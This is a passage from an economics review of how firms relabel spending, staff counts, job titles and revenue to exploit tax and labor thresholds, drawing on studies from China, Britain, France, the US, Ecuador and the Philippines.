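The 24.2 percent is also a share of all the research that participants reported, including what they would have done anyway, so the relabeled share of the increase is larger. Suppose a typical participant reports 100, of which 24 is relabeled and 76 is real. The median participant raised its real research by 16.4 percent, so it would have done about 65 without the program. The increase is therefore 35, of which 11 is real and 24 is relabeled. This suggests that about two thirds of the increase was relabeled, though the calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median. A simpler calculation in the appendix implies only about one third. The program clearly caused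 both real research and relabeling, but the division of the increase between them is less certain than the 24.2 percent suggests.

The productivity estimate relies more heavily on the model. Firms above the threshold are more productive than firms below it, but this may be partly because productive firms are more likely to join. The model accounts for this by simulating which firms join, and participants turn out to be 13.5 percent more productive than firms in the affected range that stay out. If the model gets this selection wrong, the estimated effect of research will be wrong too. Chen and colleagues tested one such possibility, that productive firms face lower certification costs, and got almost the same results. Their estimate also falls within the range of 2 to 17 percent that they cite from earlier studies, mostly of richer countries. The 9 percent figure for a doubling of research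 is a simple extrapolation from small changes, and the model's exact formula gives about 6.5 percent.

Relabeling can also make real research look less productive than it is. If a quarter of a firm's reported research spending is actually office costs, dividing its productivity gain by the reported total understates the return on its real research. Chen and colleagues argue that this explains why some earlier studies found low returns to research in China.

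Chen and colleagues tested how much their results depend on treating the drop in administrative expenses as relabeling by assuming that a quarter of it was real reallocation. The relabeled share fell from 24.2 to 21.7 percent, and the estimated effect on productivity hardly changed. When they used a different formula for the cost of relabeling, the share was 23.2 percent. These results are reassuring, but they don't show how the estimates would change if most of the drop was real. The tax records cannot rule that out, and finding out would require auditing a sample of firms.

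### When a threshold works better than a tax credit

Economists usually dislike notches because a firm just below one may act wastefully to reach it, while firms further away have no incentive to respond. Many countries instead give a tax credit for each additional dollar of research. The United States, for example, offers a 20 percent credit on qualifying research above a base amount. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with such a credit.

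Suppose a firm would spend 100 on research without the credit and spends 102 with it. At a 25 percent tax rate, the credit is worth 15 percent after tax, so the government pays 0.30 for the extra 2. If 24 percent of the research the firm reports is relabeled, it reports about 134. The government then pays about 5.1 on the 34 above the original 100, or 17 times as much for the same 2 of extra research. Most firms were already doing about as much research as suited them, so a small credit changes little real activity, but the government also pays it on every relabeled expense.

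The researchers' ratio of revenue lost to research gained is 2.5 for InnoCom. For the credit, it is 0.15 if nobody relabels and 4.13 if firms relabel 24 percent. The two policies have the same ratio when firms relabel about 14 percent under the credit.

The amount of relabeling under the credit is an assumption. When the researchers kept the relabeling cost they had estimated for InnoCom, firms did not relabel at all under the credit, because each relabeled yuan earned only a small credit, and the credit was a much better policy than InnoCom. They argue that this is unrealistic because relabeling would become cheaper under a credit. Firms have to apply for InnoCom, so the authorities can concentrate their audits on applicants. A credit is open to every firm, so the same inspectors would have to cover many more returns and each firm would be less likely to be caught. This is plausible, but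 it can't be tested with the Chinese data because they don't cover such a credit.

The threshold also affects which firms take part. Chen and colleagues estimate that a minimum of 6 percent with a tax rate of 17 percent would produce about as much real research as the current policy for large firms, at a lower cost. Only firms with good projects would find it worthwhile to reach that minimum. A lower minimum or a bigger tax cut brings in firms with worse projects, which relabel more. At the 6 percent minimum, cutting the preferential rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points.

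The program may still not be worth its cost. The researchers estimate that it lowers welfare by 0.14 percent if research benefits only the firm that does it, almost entirely because of what firms spend on certification and relabeling. The program breaks even if a doubling of research by all research-performing firms raises each firm's productivity by 6.9 percent through shared knowledge, and some studies have found effects of about 20 percent. Given Chetty's point about fines, the estimated loss may be a little too high, because the researchers count the expected punishment for relabeling as wasted resources.

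### Research claims in the United States and Britain

Slemrod and Yitzhaki had only anecdotes about US firms that described ordinary business as research after Congress introduced a tax credit for research. *Limits of tax regulation* (2019) examined companies that seemed to classify indirect costs as research, where the tax rules are ambiguous. An increase of one standard deviation in this practice was associated with a 1.7 percent reduction in the effective tax rate in the company's accounts and a 1.5 percent reduction in the cash rate. These companies also set aside more money for tax savings that might not survive an audit, which suggests that their managers doubted some of the claims.

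Firms have reasons other than tax to relabel spending as research. Shen (2013) points out that investors treat research as an investment and not just a cost, so managers benefit from reporting more of it even without a tax credit. US accounting rules leave managers considerable discretion because they describe research in general terms and give an explicitly incomplete list of examples. In China, the clustering of firms at the tax thresholds makes a tax motive much easier to establish.

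Britain provides better evidence on what happens when a general research subsidy has few checks. The cost of its tax relief for companies' research spending rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23. Only about 100 people worked on checking claims in 2020–21, according to *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), a report by HMRC, the British tax authority. Until August 2023, about half of claimants sent no information beyond the claim itself.

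HMRC then audited a random sample of small companies' claims in detail. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reports that the audit raised the estimated rate of error and fraud in the small-company scheme for 2020–21 from 5.5 to 24.4 percent. For 2021–22, the rate was 25.8 percent in that scheme and 4.6 percent in the other, and 30 percent of small companies' claims were entirely wrong.

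Tax Policy Associates (2024), a British research group, estimated the total loss since 2014 at up to £10 billion. This is a rough guess because, for the years before the random audits, it assumes that error and fraud started at zero in 2013–14 and rose in a straight line.

The British rate for small companies is coincidentally close to the relabeled share in China. The Chinese figure is the relabeled share of the research that large firms in InnoCom reported. The British figure is the share of relief that small companies claimed wrongly, whether by honest mistake or fraud. Inspectors read the British claims, whereas Chen and colleagues had to infer relabeling from a pattern in the accounts.

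HMRC illustrates the problem with a small restaurant whose owner lets an agent file a claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000, and the agent keeps £1,600. A year later HMRC rejects the claim and asks for the £4,000 back with interest. The owner may have believed that the recipes counted, but the agent had a clearer incentive to stretch the definition of R&D. More than 90 percent of claims with signs of fraud used a bank account in someone else's name. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), a blog post, mentions a claim for footballers' wages that the tax lawyer Dan Neidle had written about.

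Britain has since adopted some of the features that Chen and colleagues credit with limiting relabeling in China. Some companies must notify HMRC before they claim, and every claim must describe the research. By 2023–24, HMRC had over 500 people working on compliance and checked 17 percent of claims, up from 10 percent a year earlier. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The value of claims fell most among those below £20,000, and the sectors with the biggest reductions were hospitality and arts and entertainment, where one would expect little research. This suggests that many of the claims that disappeared had been for ordinary spending.

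The National Audit Office reports a revised estimate of 9.9 percent for error and fraud in Britain's research relief in 2022–23. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a summary by a firm that advises on research claims, gives HMRC's latest estimate as 6.4 percent, or £493 million, for 2023–24. It also gives a projection of about 5.3 percent for each of the next two years. The projections are not audit results, and Britain changed the relief during this period, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from better checks. The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of error and fraud in the relief.

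ABGI UK suggests that further reductions will be harder, and that stricter checks might discourage real research. Inspectors can quickly reject a restaurant's claim that its recipes are research, but when a software company records half of a manager's salary as research, they need to find out what she worked on.

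## Labor rules that depend on a head count or a job title

Chen and colleagues had to infer relabeling from other lines in Chinese firms' accounts because nobody outside a firm records how much research it does. A firm's head count is easier to check. French employers enter their number of employees on the tax return and also report each employee's pay and dates of work to the social security system. Economists using these two sources have reached very different conclusions about how firms respond to a labor rule that depends on their size.

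### French firms with 49 employees

A French company takes on a group of extra duties when it reaches 50 employees. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, describe those in force between 2000 and 2015. The main ones were:

- holding elections for a works council, a body of employees that the employer must inform before decisions such as mass layoffs, and giving it a room, a budget of 0.2 percent of the wage bill and paid time for its members
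- setting up a health and safety committee
- sharing part of the profit with workers
- reporting all labor contracts to the government every month
- drawing up a plan to save jobs before dismissing ten or more people within 30 days for economic reasons.

Profit sharing can cost the owners a lot. If the company and its workers do not agree on a scheme, the legal minimum is half of the net profit above 5 percent of equity, multiplied by the share of wages in value added. Suppose a firm with 50 workers has a net profit of €300,000, equity of €1 million, wages of €1.5 million and value added of €3 million. It owes its workers half of €250,000, times 0.5, which is €62,500, or €1,250 each.

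Far more French firms report 49 employees on their tax returns than report 50. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) argue that this is because some firms that would otherwise have grown past 50 stay at 49 to avoid the duties that begin at 50. They also argue that larger firms hire fewer people because each worker costs more. They found that 12 percent of firms with exactly 49 employees reported the same number the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

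To put a price on the duties, they modeled managers who differ in talent. A manager of talent *α* who employs *n* workers produces *α* × *n*^*θ*, with *θ* below 1 because she can only supervise so many people well. If the wage is *w*, her profit is

*α* × *n*^*θ* − *w* × *n* with up to 49 workers, and

*α* × *n*^*θ* − *τ* × *w* × *n* − *F* with 50 or more.

Garicano and colleagues model the duties as a fixed cost *F* and a factor *τ* that raises the cost of every worker. They set *θ* at 0.8, which implies that a firm employs about 5 percent fewer people for each 1 percent rise in its labor costs.

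They then estimated *τ* from the sizes of firms. The number of firms usually falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. If the duties were only a fixed cost, firms would pile up at 49 employees and leave a gap just above that size, after which the line would continue as before. If the duties make each worker more expensive, the line continues at a lower level. Among manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000, the line resumed at about 59 employees, roughly 9 percent lower. In the model, this drop corresponds to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

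The cost to the economy depends on how far wages can fall. If they could fall freely, workers would bear much of the burden, and Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 1.3 percent of GDP, nearly all of it the employers' cost of complying. But the French minimum wage and collective agreements limit wage cuts. If wages fall only 70 percent as much as they would in a free market, about 140,000 jobs disappear and the loss reaches 3.4 percent of GDP.

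Garicano and colleagues chose 70 percent to match the difference between France and the United States in structural unemployment, the part that remains even when the economy is doing well. This in effect attributes the difference to this one set of rules. Two other methods gave similar values, 67 and 62 percent. The estimated loss also changed a good deal before publication. In a 2013 version, using data for 2002 to 2007, they put it below 1 percent of GDP with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones.

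### The same firms in social security records

Askenazy and colleagues suspected that many firms reporting 49 employees had more. They used the start and end dates of every job in the social security records to count each firm's employees on the last day of each quarter of its tax year, then averaged the counts. Firms should have entered this same average on their tax returns, but the spike at 49 in the returns did not appear in the calculated averages.

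It also disappeared when they counted full-time equivalents, the measure the labor code uses for works councils and profit sharing. A firm with 40 full-time and 20 half-time employees has a head count of 60 but only 50 full-time equivalents. The two measures can differ without anyone lying, so comparing two head counts is the better test of misreporting.

Only 10 to 20 percent of firms near the threshold reported exactly the number of employees in the records, although about half were within one employee of it. The share of firms reporting too few rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent when the true number reached 50. Careless counting is unlikely to explain this rise, because it should produce about as many errors at 45 employees as at 50. Firms were most likely to leave out one employee when they had 50, two when they had 51, and so on. This pattern was still visible for firms that left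 out more than 20.

Errors in the social security records could also make a real spike disappear by spreading it over neighboring sizes. But if many firms really had 49 employees, random errors would make the records show some of them with 50 and others with 48. There would then be a peak of firms that reported 49 employees but had 48 in the records. Askenazy and colleagues found no such peak, which is strong evidence that many of the reports of 49 were false.

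### Duties that followed the declared number

Reporting a false number also seems to have helped firms avoid the duties. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council the following year jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the number on the tax return reached 50. It did not jump when the number of full-time equivalents reached 50, even though that was the legal threshold. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern.

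The legal test was more complicated than one year's average. Once a firm had reached 50 full-time equivalents in 12 months of the previous three years, it had to hold elections within a year. The researchers also counted the months above the threshold and still found no sign that firms followed the legal rule.

One reason is that the declared number was often the only one that outsiders could see. Firms also had to file their accounts with commercial courts, and websites published each firm's size class from these filings. A union looking for companies without a works council could use this information, but it had no access to payroll records. Even inside the firm, only an auditor appointed by the works council had a right to all the data needed for the legal count, so workers without a council could not prove that they were entitled to one.

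The jump doesn't prove that the declared number caused employers to comply. A manager who has decided to set up a works council has no reason to hide the 50th employee, but one who wants to avoid having a council does. The manager's attitude to the rule would then explain both the declared number and the decision about the council, and the chart would look the same. Some employers may also have used the wrong count.

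Firms went unpunished for reporting false head counts mainly because the numbers did not change their tax bills. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that firms face heavy fines for false social security declarations but none for a wrong head count on the tax return. The French statistical office considered the tax-return figure so unreliable that from 2008 it used other data instead where it could. Labor inspectors had the power to check a firm's size, but Askenazy and colleagues went through thousands of pages of the inspectors' reports and found no sign that they did.

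Court disputes were slow. In one case, a firm did not set up profit sharing for 2005 because it claimed to have fewer than 50 workers. An auditor for its works council, which the firm accepted only later, concluded that it had at least 50. The workers sued in 2009, and the highest civil court decided in their favor in 2017. The dispute was about the head count in three months. For November 2004, the council's auditor counted 50.31 workers and the employer's auditor counted 49.98.

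### What remains of the 3.4 percent

Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to explain their results. They pointed out that the French state employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and that a worker with a contract and pension rights is hard to hide. This is a good argument that firms weren't using unregistered workers, but a firm could register all its workers for social security and still report 49 employees on its tax return.

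They also found evidence of real adjustment. Just below the threshold, hours per worker were about 3.6 percent higher than expected, and investment per worker and productivity were unusually high. Firms with 49 workers may have asked their staff to work longer and bought machines to avoid hiring. However, misreporting could produce the same results. If a firm with 51 workers reports 49, dividing its hours or investment by 49 makes each per-worker figure about 4 percent too high. The hours data combine social security and tax records, so they may contain this error. When Askenazy and colleagues divided value added by the number of full-time equivalents in the records, they found no difference at the threshold.

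The strongest support for the original estimate comes from firms with far more than 50 employees. A firm with 300 can't plausibly report 49, so misreporting near the threshold does not explain why there are fewer large firms than the power law predicts. Garicano and colleagues also repeated their estimate with social security data, and the implied tax hardly changed.

| Measure of firm size, manufacturers in 2002 | Implied tax on labor | Standard error |
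|---|---|---|
| Head count on the tax return | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| Social security head count on December 31 | 2.1% | 0.8 |
| Social security full-time equivalents | 2.2% | 1.1 |

Askenazy and colleagues write that both the spike and the permanent drop above 50 disappear in the social security data. This may be compatible with a drop of 9 percent, which would be almost invisible in their charts because they show firms with 30 to 70 employees, a range over which the number of firms falls steeply anyway. But if the drop is too small to see, the estimate depends on the assumption that firm sizes would otherwise follow an exact power law from 10 to 1,000 employees. A slight bend in the line for some other reason would look like the effect of a tax. The estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP therefore depends on this assumption as well as the one about wages, and the spike at 49 gives it much less support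 than it seemed to.

Askenazy and colleagues also tested whether firms were holding back their growth. Firms that declared 49 employees were two to three times as likely as others to declare no change the next year, but according to the records they grew as much as firms that declared 50 or more. The researchers then compared firms with 50 to 54 employees in the records that declared fewer than 50 with those that did not, following both groups for up to 11 years before and after. Firms that underreported had grown faster beforehand, and the two groups grew at similar rates afterward. Ten years later, the firms that had underreported were almost as likely as the others to declare more than 50.

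The two groups were different from the start, as the authors stress, so comparing them doesn't show what would have happened without the threshold. They also found some sign of a real effect, since actual size varied a little less from year to year among firms just below the threshold than among firms just above it. Most of the spike was still relabeling, which many firms used to postpone the duties for a few years.

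The duties do cost firms money. Firms declaring 50 or more employees earned about €5,300 of profit per worker, compared with €6,400 for those declaring 40 to 49. For a firm with 50 workers, the gap is €55,000. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of it to works councils and profit sharing, but they seem to have made an arithmetic error. They put the works council's budget at €29,000, whereas 0.2 percent of a wage bill of about €1.45 million is €2,900. With this corrected, the two duties explain roughly €30,000 of the gap. Some of the rest may arise because very profitable firms have more to lose from profit sharing and so are more likely to underreport their head count.

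Much of this money goes to workers, so unlike wasted time, it is not a loss to the economy. The firm's choice may also be a poor measure of its costs. Askenazy and colleagues note that some managers dislike sharing authority with a works council and that others obey the law on principle. A manager who reports 49 employees to keep control may be protecting her own position more than the firm's profit.

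After 2017, France merged works councils with other staff bodies. A 2019 law, PACTE, made some duties, including profit sharing, apply only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years, which gives firms less reason to misreport a temporary increase in staff. The government cited the work of Garicano and colleagues, among other evidence, to justify the change. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities could also check firms' sizes against social security records.

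### American managers and overtime pay

Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, employers must pay most workers one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week. Managers are exempt if they receive a fixed salary above a threshold and do managerial work. The threshold was $455 a week from 2004 to 2019 and rose to $684 in 2020. The government raised it again in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the increase that November.

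Suppose a hotel needs someone at its front desk for 50 hours a week. If it pays a salary of $684 for the first 40 hours, or $17.10 an hour, each extra hour costs $25.65 and the hotel owes $940.50 a week. If it calls the employee a manager and nobody challenges the title, it pays $684. At a salary of $683, even a real manager would be entitled to overtime, so the $684 threshold is a notch where one more dollar of weekly salary can save the hotel more than $250 a week.

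The title alone does not make the employee exempt. Under federal regulations, an executive's main duty must be to manage the business or a department of it. She must also regularly direct at least two full-time employees, or the equivalent, and have the power to hire and fire or real influence over those decisions. A receptionist who supervises nobody would normally fail this test whatever the hotel calls her. The exemptions for administrative and professional staff have their own tests. Unlike the choice between paying a custodian as an employee or as a contractor in Kansas, a new title has no legal effect on its own, so it saves the employer money only if the worker doesn't know the rule or doesn't enforce it.

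In *Too Many Managers*, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Bugra Ozel (2023) looked for this practice in a large database of job listings from 2010 to 2018, when the threshold was $455 a week. They found that salaried listings with managerial titles became almost five times as common around the threshold. Some of the titles described ordinary jobs, such as a "Director of First Impression" who did the work of a front desk assistant. They estimate that employers avoided about 13.5 percent in overtime costs for each such hire. If this is a share of a $455 salary, it is about $61 a week, or the pay for three and a half hours of overtime.

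### Titles as rewards

Employers have other reasons to give workers impressive titles. A title costs nothing, may please the employee and could help her find a better job later, so a firm might offer one in place of a raise. This would explain why there are more managers at some levels of pay than at others, but not why their number suddenly increases at the salary where the overtime rule changes.

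Differences among employers also help show whether firms use these titles to avoid overtime or to reward workers. Cohen, Gurun and Ozel found more of the titles where firms had stronger bargaining power, workers had weaker legal rights and the local labor market offered workers fewer alternatives. If the titles were mainly rewards, they should be more common where employers have to compete for staff. They also found stronger effects in low-wage industries that regulators had penalized more often for overtime violations. Financially constrained firms used the titles more too, but this finding is less helpful because a firm short of cash has reason both to save on overtime and to offer titles instead of raises.

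A more serious objection is that some of the people with these titles may really be managers. An employer with an assistant manager earning $440 a week could raise her pay to $455 to make her exempt. Such raises would leave more managers just above the threshold and fewer just below it, even if every title were accurate. Raising pay is a real response, and employers do use it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage*, Simon Quach used payroll records to study increases in the threshold. He found that employers raised some salaries to just above the new level and moved other workers from salaries to hourly pay.

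Titles like "Director of First Impression" suggest that relabeling accounts for part of the fivefold increase, but the increase alone doesn't show how much. The saving per worker is also uncertain because employers can lower base pay to make up for overtime. Stephen Trejo (1991), in *The Effects of Overtime Pay Regulation on Worker Compensation*, found that base wages partly adjust in this way. If the hotel had to pay its receptionist overtime, it might offer a lower hourly rate, and her weekly pay would rise by less than $256.50. A lower rate is less likely near the minimum wage, where employers have little room to cut.

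Court cases provide better evidence on duties, although only for employers whose workers sue. In *Morgan v. Family Dollar Stores*, 1,424 store managers claimed unpaid overtime. They testified that they spent 80 to 90 percent of their time on manual work such as stocking shelves and running registers, while district managers made most of the important decisions. A jury found that the company owed them overtime, and in 2008 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $35 million. These employees did run stores and often supervised others, so a job title can sound accurate and still not match the legal definition.

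### A tax break for the opposite label

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave some workers a reason to want their pay classified as overtime. For tax years 2025 to 2028, they can deduct up to $12,500 of overtime pay, or $25,000 for a couple filing jointly. The deduction shrinks for single people with incomes above $150,000 and couples above $300,000. It covers only the extra half of time-and-a-half pay, and only overtime that the Fair Labor Standards Act requires, so exempt managers cannot claim it.

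An employer could use the deduction without changing anyone's hours or total pay. Suppose an exempt employee earns $1,100 a week and regularly works 50 hours. The firm could instead pay her $20 an hour, which comes to $800 for the first 40 hours and $300 for the other ten. Of the $300, $100 is the overtime premium, so over 50 weeks she can deduct $5,000. At a 12 percent tax rate, she saves $600 a year, and the firm pays nothing extra as long as her hours stay the same.

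This would be relabeling, though with some real consequences, as when Kansas partners gave up guaranteed payments. The firm would have to record her hours and pay her more for a 55-hour week than for a 45-hour week. It couldn't keep her pay at $1,100 by setting a new hourly rate each week, because federal rules prohibit such artificial rates.

The deduction gives the receptionist with a false title little extra reason to object. She would gain about $12,800 a year in overtime pay, by the earlier figures, if she were reclassified as hourly, while the deduction would save her roughly $500 in tax. The hotel gains nothing from the deduction, so it has the same reason as before to call her a manager.

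Evidence on how employers have responded is still thin. Congress passed the act in July 2025 but applied the deduction from January, so for the first half of the year it covered overtime that people had already worked. The tax authorities also did not require employers to report the qualifying amount separately for 2025, so many workers had to calculate it from their pay stubs. Employers must report it from 2026, but the first full year of figures will not be available until 2027.

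In October 2007, France exempted overtime pay from income tax and reduced the social security contributions on it. *The Detaxation of Overtime Hours* (2014), by Pierre Cahuc and Stéphane Carcillo, compares employees in France with people who lived there but worked across the border, where the exemption did not apply. It finds no significant effect on total hours worked. Highly qualified employees did declare more overtime, however, and Cahuc and Carcillo conclude that these workers and their employers had room to adjust the hours they reported. The American deduction is smaller and covers only part of overtime pay, so it should produce a weaker response, but it may still increase the overtime on tax returns without a similar increase in work.

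Alabama similarly exempted overtime pay from state income tax between January 2024 and June 2025. The exemption cost several times the legislature's original estimate. Like the unexpectedly large number of claimants in Kansas, this cost doesn't show whether employers relabeled pay, because the state may have underestimated how much overtime people already worked.

### Records that expose a label

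The French study is more convincing about relabeling than the American one because the researchers could compare two reports about the same firm. If a firm reported 49 employees on its tax return but paid social security contributions for 53, the researchers could tell that one number was wrong without guessing the firm's motive. Cohen, Gurun and Ozel had the advertised title and salary, but no separate record of what the person did in the job. They had to infer false titles from the jump at the threshold and from jobs that looked ordinary.

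Better payroll data would help only partly. US employers must record the hours of employees who are entitled to overtime, but not those of exempt employees. A hotel that classifies its receptionist as a manager can therefore stop keeping the records she would need to claim overtime. To check whether the title fits the job, researchers would have to observe the work or ask the employees, as the jury in the Family Dollar case did. The French head count was much easier to check because a firm that left four workers off its tax return still had to report them to the social security system.

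## Ecuador notifies firms of unreported revenue

Ecuador's tax authority made the same kind of comparison as the economists who studied French head counts, and it told the firms what it found. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how the firms changed their returns.

Companies in Ecuador list on their monthly value-added tax returns how much they bought from each supplier. The tax authority can add up these lists to work out how much a supplier sold to other firms. It also has data on card sales, exports and bank interest. Together these sources miss most cash sales to consumers, so their total is roughly a minimum for a company's true revenue. Yet 24 percent of company tax returns for 2009 and 2010 reported less revenue than this minimum.

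The authority had rarely used the information before 2011. That August and September it e-mailed notices about 3,136 returns for 2008, and in March and April 2012 it sent 4,857 more about returns for 2009 and 2010. Every notice asked the company to file an amended return. In the first round, the authority told companies only that their reported revenue was too low, but in the later notices it also gave its own figure. In the example Carrillo and colleagues reproduce, the company had declared $190,500 and the authority had calculated $255,300.

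By then the tax years in question were over, so a company could no longer change what it had sold or when, and any change to its return was purely a change in reporting. The researchers compared each company's return before and after the notice, assuming the company would not otherwise have amended it. This assumption seems safe, since companies that received no notice almost never amended old returns.

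Only 19 percent of notified companies amended their returns in the first round, 11 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third. About 7 percent of the e-mails bounced, and others probably went unread. The authority could prosecute a company for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive. Companies with large gaps were no more likely to respond than those with small ones.

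### One return before and after the notice

Companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap when the notice gave the authority's figure, but only 36 cents when it didn't. When the notice gave a figure, more than a third of all amended returns matched it exactly. The authority had changed how it selected companies between the rounds, which may explain part of the difference, but the exact matches leave little doubt that companies were responding to the figure.

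They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. To see how this affects a tax bill, suppose the company in the sample notice had originally reported costs of $180,000. Companies in Ecuador must pay 15 percent of their profit to employees and then 25 percent tax on the rest, so the tax is 21.25 percent of profit.

| | Original return | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Revenue corrected, costs raised by 96 cents per dollar |
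|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,000 | $180,000 | $242,208 |
| Profit | $10,500 | $75,300 | $13,092 |
| Profit as share of revenue | 5.5% | 29.5% | 5.1% |
| Tax | $2,231 | $16,001 | $2,782 |

The company admits to $64,800 of unreported revenue and pays $551 more tax. If it had left its reported costs unchanged, the increase would have been $13,770.

Companies that filed amended returns added, on average, $86,036 of revenue and $80,184 of costs, and their tax rose by $1,851. The notices brought in about $2 million in total. The same companies would have paid about $23 million more if they had accepted the tax authority's revenue figure and changed nothing else.

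The margin in the table, profit as a share of revenue, helps explain why companies added slightly less in costs than in revenue. Tax officials told the researchers that they look at this margin when deciding which companies to audit, and many owners and accountants said they watch it carefully. Adding costs lowers the tax but also the margin, which makes an audit more likely. The company in the example ends up with nearly the same margin as before.

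Coles and colleagues' method counts proportional changes in revenue and deductions as real. This is a problem in Ecuador, where firms' reported revenue and costs rose almost in proportion although their real activity had not changed.

Unlike most of the earlier studies, this design can show whether a company switches to another way of reporting less profit when one becomes riskier. The authority made it riskier to leave out revenue, while the tax rate and the company's past business stayed the same. The researchers could then check whether the company changed other lines of the same return. If it added false costs, that is some evidence of a robust objective, meaning that the company kept trying to lower its reported profit by other means.

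### Incomplete books or false costs

The added costs may have been genuine. A company that forgot to include one of its shops in its return, for example, would have left out both the shop's sales and its costs, and a notice about the sales would prompt it to add both. The small increase in tax would then be correct.

Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this was the usual case. Among companies that raised their revenue, 38 percent had originally reported none, which is hard to do by accident. If companies had left out part of an ordinary business, those with high margins on the original return should also have had high margins on the added part, but the two were uncorrelated. The added costs also tended to be hard to check, such as legal and consulting services, and the line companies changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

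Companies added about a third of the gap after the first round of notices, which didn't name a figure. A company correcting an honest mistake would have looked through its books and added all the missing revenue even without a figure, so many of these companies were probably guessing how much the authority knew.

It is harder to rule out that companies had deliberately hidden real costs along with real sales. In the researchers' model, a company that wants to report a profit of 10 does best to report as little revenue as possible, because the same profit looks healthier on a smaller revenue. It therefore leaves out some of its true costs too. There is some evidence that companies do this. About 26 percent of all returns, and 5 percent of those with tax to pay, showed lower costs than supplier and customs records implied. When the notice forced such a company to report more revenue, it could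 have added costs that it had really paid.

If these companies' true profit was higher than they reported, they had still been evading tax, but they did not need to invent anything to keep the tax low. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake, but they don't estimate how much. To find out, the authority would have to audit the companies in person, the expensive work that the notices were meant to avoid.

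The results also describe only the minority of firms that responded. Firms that ignored the notice had no need to adjust their costs because underreporting revenue still worked for them.

### Card payments in the United States

The United States began a similar check in 2011, when it required card processors and platforms such as PayPal to report each business's yearly payment total to the IRS on Form 1099-K. The business received a copy, so it knew what had been reported. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) studied the tax returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. About 1 million of the 23 million sole proprietors received the form.

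They found little overall effect. Reported receipts grew at the same rate among businesses new to this kind of reporting and those whose clients had already been reporting payments to the IRS for years. But around a tenth of the businesses that received the form declared receipts within 5 percent of the total on it, as one would expect if their owners admitted only what the IRS already knew.

For these businesses, the researchers estimated how far receipts in 2011 departed from their earlier trend, relative to businesses for which the form covered less than half of receipts. Businesses that matched the form exactly raised their reported receipts by 20.3 percent and their expenses by 16.7 percent. Most of the increase in expenses was in the line "Other Expenses", much as in Ecuador. About 30 percent of the businesses that matched exactly filed a business return only because of the form, and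 new filers were especially likely to report expenses exactly equal to receipts, which leaves no profit to tax.

The percentages alone do not show that higher expenses canceled out the extra receipts. For a business with receipts of 100 and expenses of 60, these increases would add 20.3 to receipts but only 10 to expenses. However, the researchers found no clear effect on net income. For businesses that reported close to the form's total, growth in median net income was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than the year before.

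This evidence is weaker than Ecuador's in two respects. First, the researchers had to identify the affected businesses by what they reported, and some businesses match the form because all their sales are electronic. Among businesses that received the form only from platforms, 42 percent reported sales within 5 percent of the form's total. However, nail salons, which usually take some cash, were the most common type of business among the exact matchers. Second, the returns covered current business, so a salon may have reported higher expenses because it was busier.

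Some cities required taxis to accept cards, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on what the businesses reported. After the form was introduced, taxi businesses in those cities reported more receipts than similar ones elsewhere. Their reported expenses rose by a similar amount, so their taxable income hardly changed.

Adhikari, Alm and Harris (2020) are more positive. In *Information Reporting and Tax Compliance*, they report that the form had significant effects on compliance that varied by type of business.

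Owners could also have refused cards or limited their sales on a platform. Platforms had to report a business only if it received more than $20,000 in over 200 transactions. Slemrod and colleagues found no sign that businesses stayed under these limits. Reporting a larger figure under "Other Expenses" avoids the lost sales that come with turning away customers, and it has no consequences unless an auditor asks about it.

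### Import inspections in the Philippines

Firms in Ecuador and the United States could adjust another line on the same return, while importers in the Philippines changed how they brought in their goods. The Philippine government paid private companies to inspect goods in the country of origin so that importers could not declare false values to reduce the duty. From November 1989 to February 1992, it required these inspections only for imports from nine Asian countries, including Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large orders or understated their value.

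The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from everywhere else, which needed no inspection. Shipments valued between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply after the first cut, because importers moved below the new limit, and fell just as sharply after the second.

By the end, the share of imports from the nine countries arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 had fallen by 1.7 percentage points relative to other countries. The share going to export processing zones had risen by 2.7 points. Factories in these zones could import materials without duty or inspection, and some goods leaked from the zones into the domestic market.

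Yang found that products with higher tariffs moved to the zones more, which should not have happened if importers wanted only to avoid the delay of an inspection. For a product group with average import volumes, such as paper, a tariff 10 percentage points higher led an additional 1.6 percent of the group's imports to shift to the zones.

To explain why more goods entered the zones than left the small shipments, Yang uses a simple model. An importer owes duty of *D* and evades a share *x* of it. This costs *c* × *x*², because evasion becomes riskier as it grows, plus a fixed cost *F* for setting up the method. The gain is

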